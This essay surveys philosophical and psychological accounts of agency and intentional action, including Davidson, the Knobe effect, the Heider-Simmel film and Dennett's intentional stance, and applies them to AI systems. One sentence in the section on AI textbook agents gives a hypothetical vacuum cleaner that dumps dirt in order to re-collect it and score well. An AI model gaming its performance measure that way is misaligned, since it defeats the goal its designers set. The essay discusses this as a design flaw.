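# What it means for a machine to act: agency in moral philosophy and cognitive psychology, applied to artificial agents

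## What it means to act

A person can raise her arm, but her arm can also go up without her raising it, for instance when someone tickles her in her sleep. Philosophers of action ask what the first case has that the second lacks. Many start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's version of the question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats as the classic one: what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it?

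In this field, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. An action is something an agent does, not something that merely happens to it. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, gives examples of movements that merely happen to a person, such as a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, or a leg that kicks because of the knee reflex. The distinction also applies to thought, since a person may reason her way to the solution of a problem, or it may come to her while her mind wanders. Psychologists and neuroscientists also treat the difference as real and study the control processes behind it.

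Most of this work concerned healthy adult humans, with animals and infants as the hard cases. AI researchers now also call many of their systems agents, and people still disagree about whether they use the word in the same sense as philosophers.

### One event, several descriptions

Suppose a man comes home and flips a switch. He turns on the light, illuminates the room, and alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, argues that the man did one thing, which we can describe in four ways. He turned on the light intentionally but alerted the burglar unintentionally. Since these are two descriptions of a single event, we can only ask whether the event was intentional under a particular description.

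On Davidson's test for action, a person is the agent of an event if there is at least one description under which he did it intentionally. Someone who tips out his cup to get rid of the coffee spills it intentionally. Someone who tips it out believing it holds tea does not spill the coffee intentionally, but the spill is still his action because he meant to empty the cup. If somebody else bumps his hand, the spill is not his action, because he did not do it intentionally under any description. The test counts mistakes as actions, which seems right. A person who misreads a sign does not mean to misread it, but he is reading it intentionally.

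When someone does something intentionally, their agency extends to whatever that act causes, including effects they never foresaw. Davidson thought that the initial act is always a movement of the body, in a broad sense that includes standing still and doing sums in one's head, and that the rest "is up to nature".

Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, held instead that the man at the switch performs four actions, and that his flipping of the switch "generates" the other three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, most philosophers now think that little else depends on the count. On either count, the man's unintentional action depends on an intentional one.

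### What Anscombe and Davidson share

The standard conception of action in philosophy makes two claims. The first is that intentional action is more basic than action in general, so one explains what an action is by first explaining what it is to do something intentionally. The second is that acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason.

The conception goes back to Davidson and the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. One of her examples of an involuntary movement is the muscle jerk people sometimes feel as they fall asleep. They know without looking that it has happened, but they had no reason for it.

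"Reason" has a thin meaning in this literature. A cook adds sage to a stew because he wants it to taste better and believes that sage will do that. One can lay out his reason as a short argument: improving the taste is desirable; adding sage will improve the taste; so adding sage is desirable. Davidson supposes only that the cook could have reasoned this way, given the time and an awareness of his own attitudes, not that he did. The reason also does not have to be a good one. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint but never thinks it worth doing, and who would still act for a reason if he gave in.

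Anscombe and Davidson disagree about how a reason explains an action. Anscombe appealed to the order of means and ends in what the agent is doing, which the agent herself knows. Davidson said that reasons are causes.

### The standard theory

Davidson's answer grew into the standard theory of action, which says that behaviour is intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Suppose that the raised arm belongs to a driver who is about to turn. In its usual modern form the theory gives this account of what happens:

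1. The driver wants to signal the turn (a desire).
2. He believes that raising his arm will signal it (a belief).
3. The desire and the belief together cause an intention to raise his arm.
4. The intention causes the arm to go up.

So nothing in the movement itself makes it an action. What is left over, after Wittgenstein's subtraction, is a causal history.

Davidson argues that a reason must cause an action to explain it. Showing what the agent saw in favor of the action is not enough, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber, wanting both a haircut and a cream soda and knowing that Gus provides both. Either desire, together with the matching belief about Gus, would make sense of the trip. If Larry went for the haircut, Davidson says, this is because the desire for a haircut caused him to go and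 the desire for a soda did not. Philosophers who reject the causal theory need another way to explain which reason he acted on. Some appeal to what Larry would have done had one of the two reasons been missing.

The best-known early objection came from A. I. Melden. He argued that a cause must be logically separate from its effect, whereas an intention to signal is part of what makes a movement count as intentional signalling. The objection fails because it confuses events with our descriptions of them. Calling a burn a sunburn implies that the sun caused it, but the sun is still separate from the burn.

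In 1963 Davidson explained action with only a belief and a desire, and treated talk of "the intention with which" someone acts as a way of redescribing the action. But a man may intend to build a squirrel house and never start, and by 1978 Davidson had concluded that such an intention must be a state in its own right. Michael Bratman, the philosopher who did most to develop this point, held that intentions settle what a person will do in a way that desires do not. Someone can spend months wanting clean teeth and believing that they require a trip to the dentist, but set off only when he intends to go.

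The theory requires an agent to have a certain internal organisation, but not to be made of any particular material. An artificial system could meet this requirement if it really had beliefs, desires and intentions, and if these produced its behaviour in the right way. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have such states and about what "in the right way" means. The second problem arises for humans as much as for machines.

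### When the right causes work in the wrong way

In 1973, Davidson published an example that challenges his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and the rope slips. His desire and belief cause the movement they give him a reason to make, but he does not let go intentionally, and on most accounts he does not *do* anything.

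In a case due to Roderick Chisholm, a nephew plans to kill his uncle for the inheritance. On the drive to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew acts, since he drives, steers, and kills a man. But he does not kill his uncle intentionally, even though he intended to kill him and was driving there because of that intention.

Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. The climber's chain goes wrong between his mind and his hands, so there is no action. The nephew does perform several actions, but his chain goes wrong afterward, in the outside world, and the theory misclassifies one of the results.

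One plausible way to handle the nephew case is to require that events at least roughly follow the agent's plan, and Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed a condition of this kind. The nephew planned to go to his uncle's house, and hitting a stranger on the way was not part of that plan. Because few plans unfold exactly as intended, the word "roughly" is needed, and it leaves some cases unclear, but ordinary judgements about what people do intentionally also have unclear cases.

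The climber's case is harder. Mele has also suggested that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. The climber fails this condition even if he formed an intention to let go, because his attack of nerves came between the intention and the slipping of the rope. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between intention and movement in every action, so a defender of the condition has to say which intermediate steps are harmless.

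Other philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, a man letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently, while shaking hands would not have adjusted. This seems to me the most promising of the simple repairs, but even a thermostat is sensitive to circumstances, so the condition must also require the movement to respond to what the agent is trying to bring about.

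Harry Frankfurt thought the mistake was to look at what comes before the movement. For him, an action is behaviour that is guided while it is happening. Kieran Setiya turned this into a condition on causes, requiring the desire to start the behaviour and then keep guiding it towards its object, as the climber's desire plainly did not. The account is circular if "guidance" just means that the agent is in control, because it then assumes what it was supposed to explain.

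More recent proposals draw on cognitive science to explain the climber's failure to act. They point to a lack of attention, to the fine-grained intentions that steer particular muscle movements, or to the pathways that make behaviour flexible. Goldman had suggested as early as 1970 that specifying the right kind of causation was a job for empirical research, not philosophy.

There is no agreed solution to the problem of deviance. Davidson despaired of finding one and called his own formula, on which attitudes cause the action "in the right way", incomplete and unsatisfactory. Some critics see a deeper problem. They think that a theory that mentions only states and events causing other states and events leaves out the agent. Mele replies that the agent is not left out, because a human agent is a human being who acts, and the theory describes what happens when she does. The critics' own theories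 are not obviously better. Some treat causation by the agent as a basic fact, which names the agent's control without explaining it, and Sarah Paul has argued that rivals to the causal theory face problems that parallel deviance.

I don't think deviance refutes the theory, but it does limit what the theory can show. Davidson suggested reading the theory as giving only necessary conditions. On that reading, we can use it to conclude that something without beliefs, desires or intentions does not act intentionally, but not that something which has them and moves accordingly acts intentionally.

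### Is it an agent, and was that its action?

The climber's slip is puzzling because he is clearly an agent, but it is unclear whether this movement of his hands is an action. Wong separates the question of whether a system can act at all from the question of whether a given stretch of its behaviour is an exercise of its agency or merely something that happens to it. The question about the system comes first, because if it cannot act, none of its behaviour is action.

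Philosophers have mostly skipped the question of whether something can act at all, because they were writing about human adults, but it can't be skipped for infants, animals and machines. Showing that a machine can work properly or break down does not show that it acts, even though one can always find some contrast inside a machine that resembles the one between doing and undergoing. Wong's example is the contrast between an output that a system produces through learning and one caused by a glitch in a circuit. But a printer that prints a letter differs in much the same way from one that prints gibberish because of a fault, and few people would conclude that the first printer acts.

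The two questions are partly connected. Wong notes that deciding whether a system is an agent requires some idea of which parts of its normal behaviour would be its actions if it were one.

### The engineer's agent

AI textbooks usually take for granted that machines can act. Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A program that reads keystrokes and writes files qualifies. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

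The definition comes with a simple piece of mathematics. Let P be the set of things the agent can perceive at a moment and A the set of things it can do. Then P\* is the set of all possible histories of perception, and a function

f : P\* → A

describes the agent's behaviour completely, by assigning an action to every history. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the square it occupies is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. Nothing more is needed for it to be an agent in this sense.

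A rational agent, in the same sense, picks the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and any knowledge the designer built in. The designer normally chooses the measure and may choose a bad one. If the measure rewards the amount of dirt collected, a rational vacuum cleaner may dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again.

Wong complains that the textbook starts from the "entirely undefended premise" that artificial systems are agents. The complaint has some force, because the definition uses the word "acting", which philosophers are trying to explain, so anyone who cites it to show that machines act has assumed the conclusion. But Russell and Norvig do not offer it for that purpose. They call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They say one could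 view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

The two vocabularies differ in other ways too. For Russell and Norvig, a system is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own perceptions and learning instead of its designer's prior knowledge. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium at which philosophers and AI researchers compared how they use "agent". Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, argued there that agency involves pursuing one's *own* ends, whereas AI systems pursue ends that people assign to them. Jeff Sebo of New York University warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, whose aims also depend heavily on biology and upbringing.

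In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the dust level has them only to a low degree, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent, unlike a speck of dust drifting around the same room. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a similar profile that includes long-term planning and acting for reasons. Profiles make systems easier to compare, but they leave open the older question of whether the vacuum cleaner's "representations" and "goals" are real, which matters to anyone who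 thinks that acting requires real beliefs and desires.

### Looking inside and looking at behaviour

Wong finds two approaches in the literature to deciding whether a system is an agent. Followers of the architectural approach identify the inner organisation that gives undisputed agents the capacity to act, then check whether the candidate has it. They disagree about which organisation matters. Anscombe and Davidson point to the capacity to reason, physiologists to the nervous system's central control of behaviour, as opposed to reflexes, and a biological school to the way living things maintain themselves. On that basis, the biological school grants even bacteria a minimal agency that needs no thoughts.

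The behavioural approach studies a system as a field biologist might study a new species, only by watching it and interacting with it. Alan Turing took this approach in his 1950 test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Daniel Dennett also took it when he proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if we must treat it as though it had them to make sense of its behaviour.

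The architectural approach tends towards chauvinism because it makes the design of the agents we happen to know a condition for all agents, without showing that no other design could produce agency. The behavioural approach attributes agency too readily, because people are quick to see it where there is none. Wong concludes that we need both approaches but gives more weight to architecture, because if we found that nothing inside a system could plausibly support the attribution of agency, we would withdraw it however well the system behaved.

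Wong applied this to ChatGPT as it stood in 2024. In one study that Wong cites, judges identified GPT-4 as human 54 per cent of the time and real humans as human 67 per cent of the time. Researchers still doubted that it was an agent, which Wong attributed partly to its weak scores on abstract reasoning puzzles and partly to the fact that nobody could explain how its architecture produced its abilities. Later models do far better on such puzzles, so the first reason no longer holds. The lack of an explanation is still a reason for doubt, and no test of behaviour can remove it.

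### Having agency and getting credit for it

Whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether people treat it as one. At the symposium that Facal describes, Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argued that language models are not agents because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She also argued that the more immediate danger is that people will treat them as agents.

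Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reject the contrast between being an agent and being seen as one. Drawing on anthropology and sociology, they argue that agency emerges from social interaction rather than residing in an individual, and that a thing's status as an agent can change with the observer and the setting. They also warn that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, because this shifts blame for harm away from the companies and their developers. I think this warning is easier to make sense of if people can be wrong to credit a model with agency, which is a reason to separate the question of whether a machine is an agent from the question of whether people see it as one. The two questions also call for different evidence, since an experiment on observers can establish when people see a machine as acting on purpose without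 establishing whether it does.

### Moral agents and moral patients

The traditional counterpart of "agent" is "patient", the thing acted upon. When fire burns a log, the fire is the agent and the log is the patient. Ethics uses both terms more narrowly. A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be right or wrong and, on most accounts, one that others can hold responsible. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while most adults are both.

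A moral agent needs more than the ability to act. A cat that stalks a bird is acting, and may well be acting on purpose, but nobody thinks it has behaved wrongly. In his contribution to the symposium, Sebo distinguished three levels of agency that may help identify what else is needed. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour and some autonomy in adapting to an environment. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the capacity to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. Sebo tied moral status and responsibility more closely to the second and third levels than to the first.

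Moral status and responsibility need not occur together. Dung asks whether agency can contribute to the moral status of non-human beings, and many philosophers would base that status on the capacity to suffer instead. Responsibility seems to require more reflection than intentional action does. A machine could therefore have the beliefs and goals needed to act intentionally, but be unable to weigh its own reasons in the way that would make blame appropriate.

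## Moving triangles and how people come to see intention

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed three groups of undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. It shows only a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around near a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They made the film by laying cardboard shapes on a glass plate and shifting them slightly between exposures. The two triangles collide several times. Later the large triangle follows the other two shapes twice around the rectangle. The two shapes then leave the picture, and the large triangle strikes the rectangle until the walls break.

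Heider and Simmel told the first group, of 34 women, only to write down what happened in the film. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the movements as the actions of living things, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, the men fight, the couple escape, and the first man wrecks his own room in a rage.

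Heider and Simmel told the second group, of 36, to treat the movements as the actions of persons, so the answers show how far people agree about the purposes they see, but not how readily they see purpose without prompting. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel attributed these interpretations to the movements. They thought the large triangle looked strong less because of its size than because it hit more often and drove the small one back. The small triangle and the disc seemed to belong together because they arrived, moved and left together. When a third group of 44 watched the film backwards, all but two again described human actions, but the stories varied much more.

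A person can write that one triangle "chases" another without believing that it wants anything. Heider and Simmel used such words in their description of the film because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. At the least, then, words about purpose were by far the easiest way to organise what the viewers saw.

### Infants and the missing obstacle

Adults know many stories about jealous rivals, so their responses to the film don't show how much of this is learned. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, studied a simpler version of the question in infants. They used habituation, a method in which experimenters repeat an event until an infant looks at it less, and then change something. If the infant looks longer at one changed event than at another, researchers infer that it expected the first one less.

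The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle approach a large one with a block standing between them. The small circle jumped over the block and came to rest beside the large circle.
2. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the block.
3. The infants then saw the small circle make the same jump over empty space, and also saw it go straight to the large circle.

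The infants looked longer at the jump. A simple preference for novelty would have produced the opposite result, since they had already seen the jump many times and the straight path was new. Other infants, who had first watched the same jump with the block placed where it obstructed nothing, did not look longer at the jump, so jumping is not just more interesting to look at. The natural explanation is that the first group saw reaching the large circle as the small circle's goal and expected it to take the most efficient route available.

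The "intentional stance" in the title is Dennett's name for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Gergely and colleagues concluded that one-year-olds can judge whether an action is a rational means to a goal, an ability the stance requires. But the infants may have done this without attributing beliefs or desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a later paper on the same experiments, opens with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a goal, whereas "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. The paper argues that infants begin with explanations of the first kind, which relate an action to an outcome and to the obstacles in the way, and later extend them to include beliefs and desires. It also reports evidence that infants recognize goals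 at nine months.

The looking times fit this more modest account at least as well. An infant can expect the circle to take a short route without attributing beliefs to it.

The moving thing also doesn't have to look like a person or an animal. Surian and Geraci list experiments in which infants read goals into the movements of a box, a flat disc and a shapeless furry object. Csibra (2003) notes in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that several theorists have proposed that infants identify goal-directed behaviour by cues in the motion itself. Such cues may help, but they can't be the whole explanation, because infants in the block experiment responded differently to the same jump depending on whether there had been anything to jump over.

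### What people mean by "intentionally"

Seeing that a shape is heading for a goal is different from judging that somebody did something intentionally. In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe investigated what goes into the second judgement. Philosophers had analysed the concept of intentional action for decades, mostly by relying on their own sense of how to use it.

Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, summarises the resulting model, which has five components. People consider a behaviour intentional if the person

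- has a desire for an outcome,
- believes that the behaviour leads to that outcome,
- forms an intention to perform it as a result,
- has the skill to perform it, and
- is aware of performing it.

In the first study, people judged how intentional 20 briefly described behaviours were. They agreed closely, with a reliability score of 0.99 out of 1, and it made no difference whether the instructions included a definition of "intentional". Malle and Knobe took this as a sign that people already have a shared concept and do not need psychologists to supply one. (A score of this kind rises with the number of raters, so it does not mean that any two people almost always gave the same answer.)

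In the second study, they asked people what it means to do something intentionally. The definitions reliably mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness. Skill came up only in the third study, when people judged a man who flipped a penny to make it land on heads. Participants accepted that he intended this result, but said he brought it about intentionally only if there was enough evidence that he had learned how.

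Desire, belief and intention are also the ingredients of the standard theory of action. Skill is an addition, and it plausibly serves some of the purpose of Davidson's phrase "in the right way", because it rules out people who get what they intended by luck. Chisholm's nephew, who killed his uncle by accident, is a little like a man whose penny lands on heads by chance.

Malle also found an experimental counterpart to Anscombe's question "Why?". One group of students rated 20 behaviours for intentionality, and another group explained them. The more intentional a behaviour was rated, the more likely the second group was to explain it by the person's reasons rather than by a mere cause, with a correlation of 0.93. Malle then reversed the procedure, using ambiguous cases such as "Vince interrupted his mother". People judged the interruption intentional when the sentence came with a reason and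 unintentional when it came with a mere cause.

People also distinguish intentions from desires. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention* (Malle and Knobe, 2001), students filled in the missing verb in sentences about Carl, who is thinking about a large donation to charity. When the sentence presented the donation as the conclusion of his reasoning, 97 per cent chose a verb such as "decided" or "planned", compared with only 43 per cent when he did not yet know much about charities. Most of the others in that second case chose "wanted". The distinction the students drew is close to Bratman's view that an intention settles what a person will do.

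Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the first of the 1997 studies twice, with 46 and then 817 participants. Agreement was again high, and giving participants a definition again made no detectable difference. People gave somewhat higher ratings when they imagined performing the behaviours themselves than when they imagined watching someone else. These replications are strong evidence that people largely agree about what is intentional. They did not test the list of five components, which came from the second and third studies.

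### The chairman who did not care

If an intentional action requires a desire for the outcome, then a foreseen but unwanted side effect should never count as intentional. Malle and Knobe had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary judgements, but Knobe (2003) withdrew it in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* after an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park.

In half of the stories, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed. In the other half, the program helps the environment, and the chairman says that he doesn't care about that.

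Of the people who read about harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about help said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference with a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill and cares only about capturing it. Seventy-seven per cent said that he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, but only 30 per cent said that he intentionally took them out of it. Across the two experiments, people's average ratings out of 6 were 4.8 for blame for the harm and 1.4 for praise for the help.

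Philosophers now call this asymmetry the Knobe effect. It is a problem for any account on which "intentionally" only describes the agent's state of mind, because the chairman seems equally indifferent in both stories. Alfred Mele had argued that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he gave up that view in response.

The effect has held up in much larger samples than the original seventy-eight passers-by. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave slightly shortened versions of the stories to 2,295 people drawn at random from the German population. In the harm story, 90.5 per cent said that the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5 per cent in the help story. The effect was stronger among managers than among other people, and about 20 percentage points weaker among first-generation immigrants than among natives.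 These comparisons were exploratory and were not corrected for the number of tests. Even for the group with the weakest predicted effect, the statistical model predicts that 71 per cent would call the harm intentional and 43 per cent the help.

*Examining the reliability of Knobe effect* (Rasouli Manesh, 2025) reports that the asymmetry did not replicate among 416 Iranian students. Each student read one of 16 new stories about a colonel who chooses a battle plan in order to survive, to die, to save his comrades or to kill enemies. As a side effect, the plan brings either a medal or disgrace, to him or to his comrades. The students' answers differed significantly from Knobe's percentages.

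This is weak evidence against the original finding. The study did not use the chairman story, only 26 students read each story, and losing one's own reputation is not a moral wrong as polluting a river is. More importantly, Rasouli Manesh compared the answers with Knobe's 82 and 23 per cent instead of comparing harm with help directly, and a group's answers can differ from both figures and still show a smaller asymmetry. The study still gives some reason to doubt that the effect holds for every good or bad side effect in every setting.

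### Why the harm looks intentional

*The Knobe Effect*, an overview by the philosopher Adam Feltz, sorts the explanations by whether they appeal to the everyday concept of intentional action.

Knobe himself attributes the asymmetry to the concept of intentional action. He thinks people properly take moral considerations into account when they decide what someone did intentionally. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008), Edouard Machery agrees that the concept produces the asymmetry but thinks that morality has nothing to do with it. He suggests that people count a cost as intentional if someone knowingly accepts it for the sake of a benefit. A man who pays an extra dollar to get the drink he wants pays it intentionally, even though he would rather not. Harm to the environment is a cost in this sense, and help is not. But the chairman doesn't care about the environment, so the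 harm is not a cost to him. Machery's explanation therefore works only if readers apply their own view of what counts as a cost.

Other philosophers think that the answers reveal little about the concept. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman argue that people avoid saying the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally because that would suggest he is not to blame. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Mark Alicke think that the wish to blame him distorts people's judgement. If the distortion came from anger or disgust, emotion should explain the effect, but *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports evidence that it does not.

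In the German survey, people who thought the harm unintentional still gave the chairman 3.7 points of blame on a scale from 1 to 6, so they did not need to call it intentional to blame him. Managers were more likely than others to call the harm intentional, but they did not blame him more. We would not expect either pattern if blame alone drove the judgement of intention, though both are correlations, and the overall link between blame and intentionality was strong. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude from the differences between groups that there is almost certainly no single true explanation. That conclusion seems premature, since one mechanism could operate more strongly in some people than in others.

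The effect may also come from the stories themselves. Lymer and Blomberg point out in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action* that the stories differ significantly from Knobe's abstract description of them. Knobe describes the chairman as merely believing that the program will have some further effect, but in the story a colleague tells him about it and he brushes the news aside. Brushing aside a warning arguably reveals more about a person than ignoring good news. McGuire (2014) goes further and argues that the effect is an artifact of hypothetical thought experiments, not a feature of how people ordinarily talk. The large replication does not rule out either objection, because it used nearly the same stories.

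### When the chairman is a robot

In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) gave the decision to a human, an android (a robot built to look very much like a person), or a humanoid robot (roughly human in shape but plainly a machine). The Knobe effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. They suggest that the effect will matter more as robots become more humanlike. They also tested existing explanations of the effect, and none accounted for it in the android.

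With only one robot of each type, it is hard to be sure that human likeness made the difference. Appearance may also not be the only influence. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a robot can make people see it as acting more intentionally. According to Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, people often explain a robot's mistakes as deliberate choices, but nobody yet knows whether this depends on how human the robot looks.

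### Agency and experience

Asking people whether a robot did one thing on purpose reveals little about what sort of mind they think it has. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied this broader question in 2007. *Mind Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2024) reports that their participants rated the extent to which various people, animals, God and a robot had particular mental capacities. Gray, Gray and Wegner then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

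The ratings fell along two dimensions. *Experience* covered personality, consciousness and the ability to feel emotions. *Agency* covered self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. This use of "agency" is narrower than the philosophical one, since a cat can act but would score low on morality and planning. The two dimensions correspond loosely to the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. People tend to hold a being responsible if they credit it with agency, and to think it deserves protection if they credit it with experience.

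Drawing on earlier research, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* that people see chatbots as having moderate agency, more than a voice assistant such as Alexa but less than more autonomous AI systems. People attribute very little capacity for experience to chatbots, though slightly more to companion chatbots such as Replika, which express emotion.

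Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people, asking them to imagine consulting a chatbot about moral dilemmas. Those who found chatbots more humanlike or more lifelike also saw them as having more agency, which here meant acting autonomously and intentionally. Those who found them more intelligent credited them with more moral ability but not more agency. So a company could perhaps make its chatbot seem more like an agent by changing its manner, without making it more capable. The survey can't establish this because it measured everything at once, and people may find chatbots more lifelike because they already think of them as agents.

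### What people believe when they say a machine wants something

People can rate a robot's mental capacities highly without believing that it has a mind. Koban and Banks, who reanalysed six studies with a total of 967 participants, distinguish between rating these capacities and saying outright that the robot has a mind. Datteri's *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025) distinguishes several attitudes people may take when they describe a robot in mental terms. A realist thinks the robot really has the mental states, a fictionalist talks about it as one would about a character in a novel, and an agnostic leaves the matter open. One of Heider and Simmel's viewers was clearly speaking as a fictionalist when she described the small triangle and the disc as "lovers in the two-dimensional world".

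Questionnaires may also miss part of what they are supposed to measure. Many researchers test whether people take the intentional stance towards robots by asking them to choose between a mental and a mechanical description of a picture. Datteri (2026) objects in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that this measures whether people attribute mental states to the robot, but not the other aspects of the stance, such as treating it as rational. The infant experiments did better here because they tested whether infants expected the circle to take a sensible route. Researchers could test adults similarly by asking them what a robot will do next.

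Better measures would show more accurately when people see agency, but they would still measure the observer. Heider and Simmel's viewers agreed that the large triangle was a bully, but it was a piece of cardboard moved by hand. Knobe says that ordinary language is not a "court of final appeal" about what is intentional. Research on the everyday concept can still help by identifying what people mean when they say a machine did something on purpose. If Malle and Knobe are right, people mean that the machine had a desire, a belief, an intention, awareness and skill, and one has to study the machine to find out whether it did.

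## A chess computer and the goals we ascribe to it

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three stances that someone playing chess against a computer can take to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the player predicts the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a flooded machine won't start. From the design stance, she ignores the materials and relies on how the machine is meant to function. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions to the next move, and she will be right unless something breaks. From the intentional stance, she predicts the move that would be most rational given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules, and its information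 about the board.

The intentional stance is risky, because its predictions fail if the program plays badly or the player can't find the best move herself. But Dennett thought the stance was a human opponent's best hope, because by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. He saw the choice of stance as practical. The same person can treat the machine as a rational opponent during the game, as a program when she wants to improve it, and as hardware when it needs repair, without contradicting herself.

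In 1971, Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. He answered it in *True Believers* (1981), where he argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this account, having a particular belief just means that the belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of the system's behaviour.

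The ascriptions have to follow rules. One first gives the system the beliefs it ought to have, which are roughly all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Then one gives it the desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will do what serves them. Without such rules, one could ascribe beliefs and desires to anything. Dennett imagines someone who says that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and the speaker chose the belief and desire to fit.

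Ascribing goals to a chess computer makes its moves much easier to predict. Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, so someone who assumes the computer is trying to win can set the rest aside.

### What a Martian physicist would miss

If the intentional stance is a short cut for people who can't do the physics, whether something has beliefs might seem to depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from the behaviour of particles, as easily as an engineer predicts what a thermostat will do. From their point of view, it seems, humans would have no beliefs.

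Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords, but they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Or suppose a woman answers the telephone, learns that the caller is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can reach the same prediction only by tracing every physical interaction along the route, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian. Dennett concludes that observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

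Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact. Anyone can transmit a picture of 900 black and white dots by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with a few stray dots among them, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so whether a pattern is real does not depend on the observer.

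He extends the idea to chess through the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule, depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, a computer built from about ten trillion of these cells could play chess. Anyone could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell at every step, but someone who realised it was playing chess could often predict the next move in her head by asking what White ought to do.

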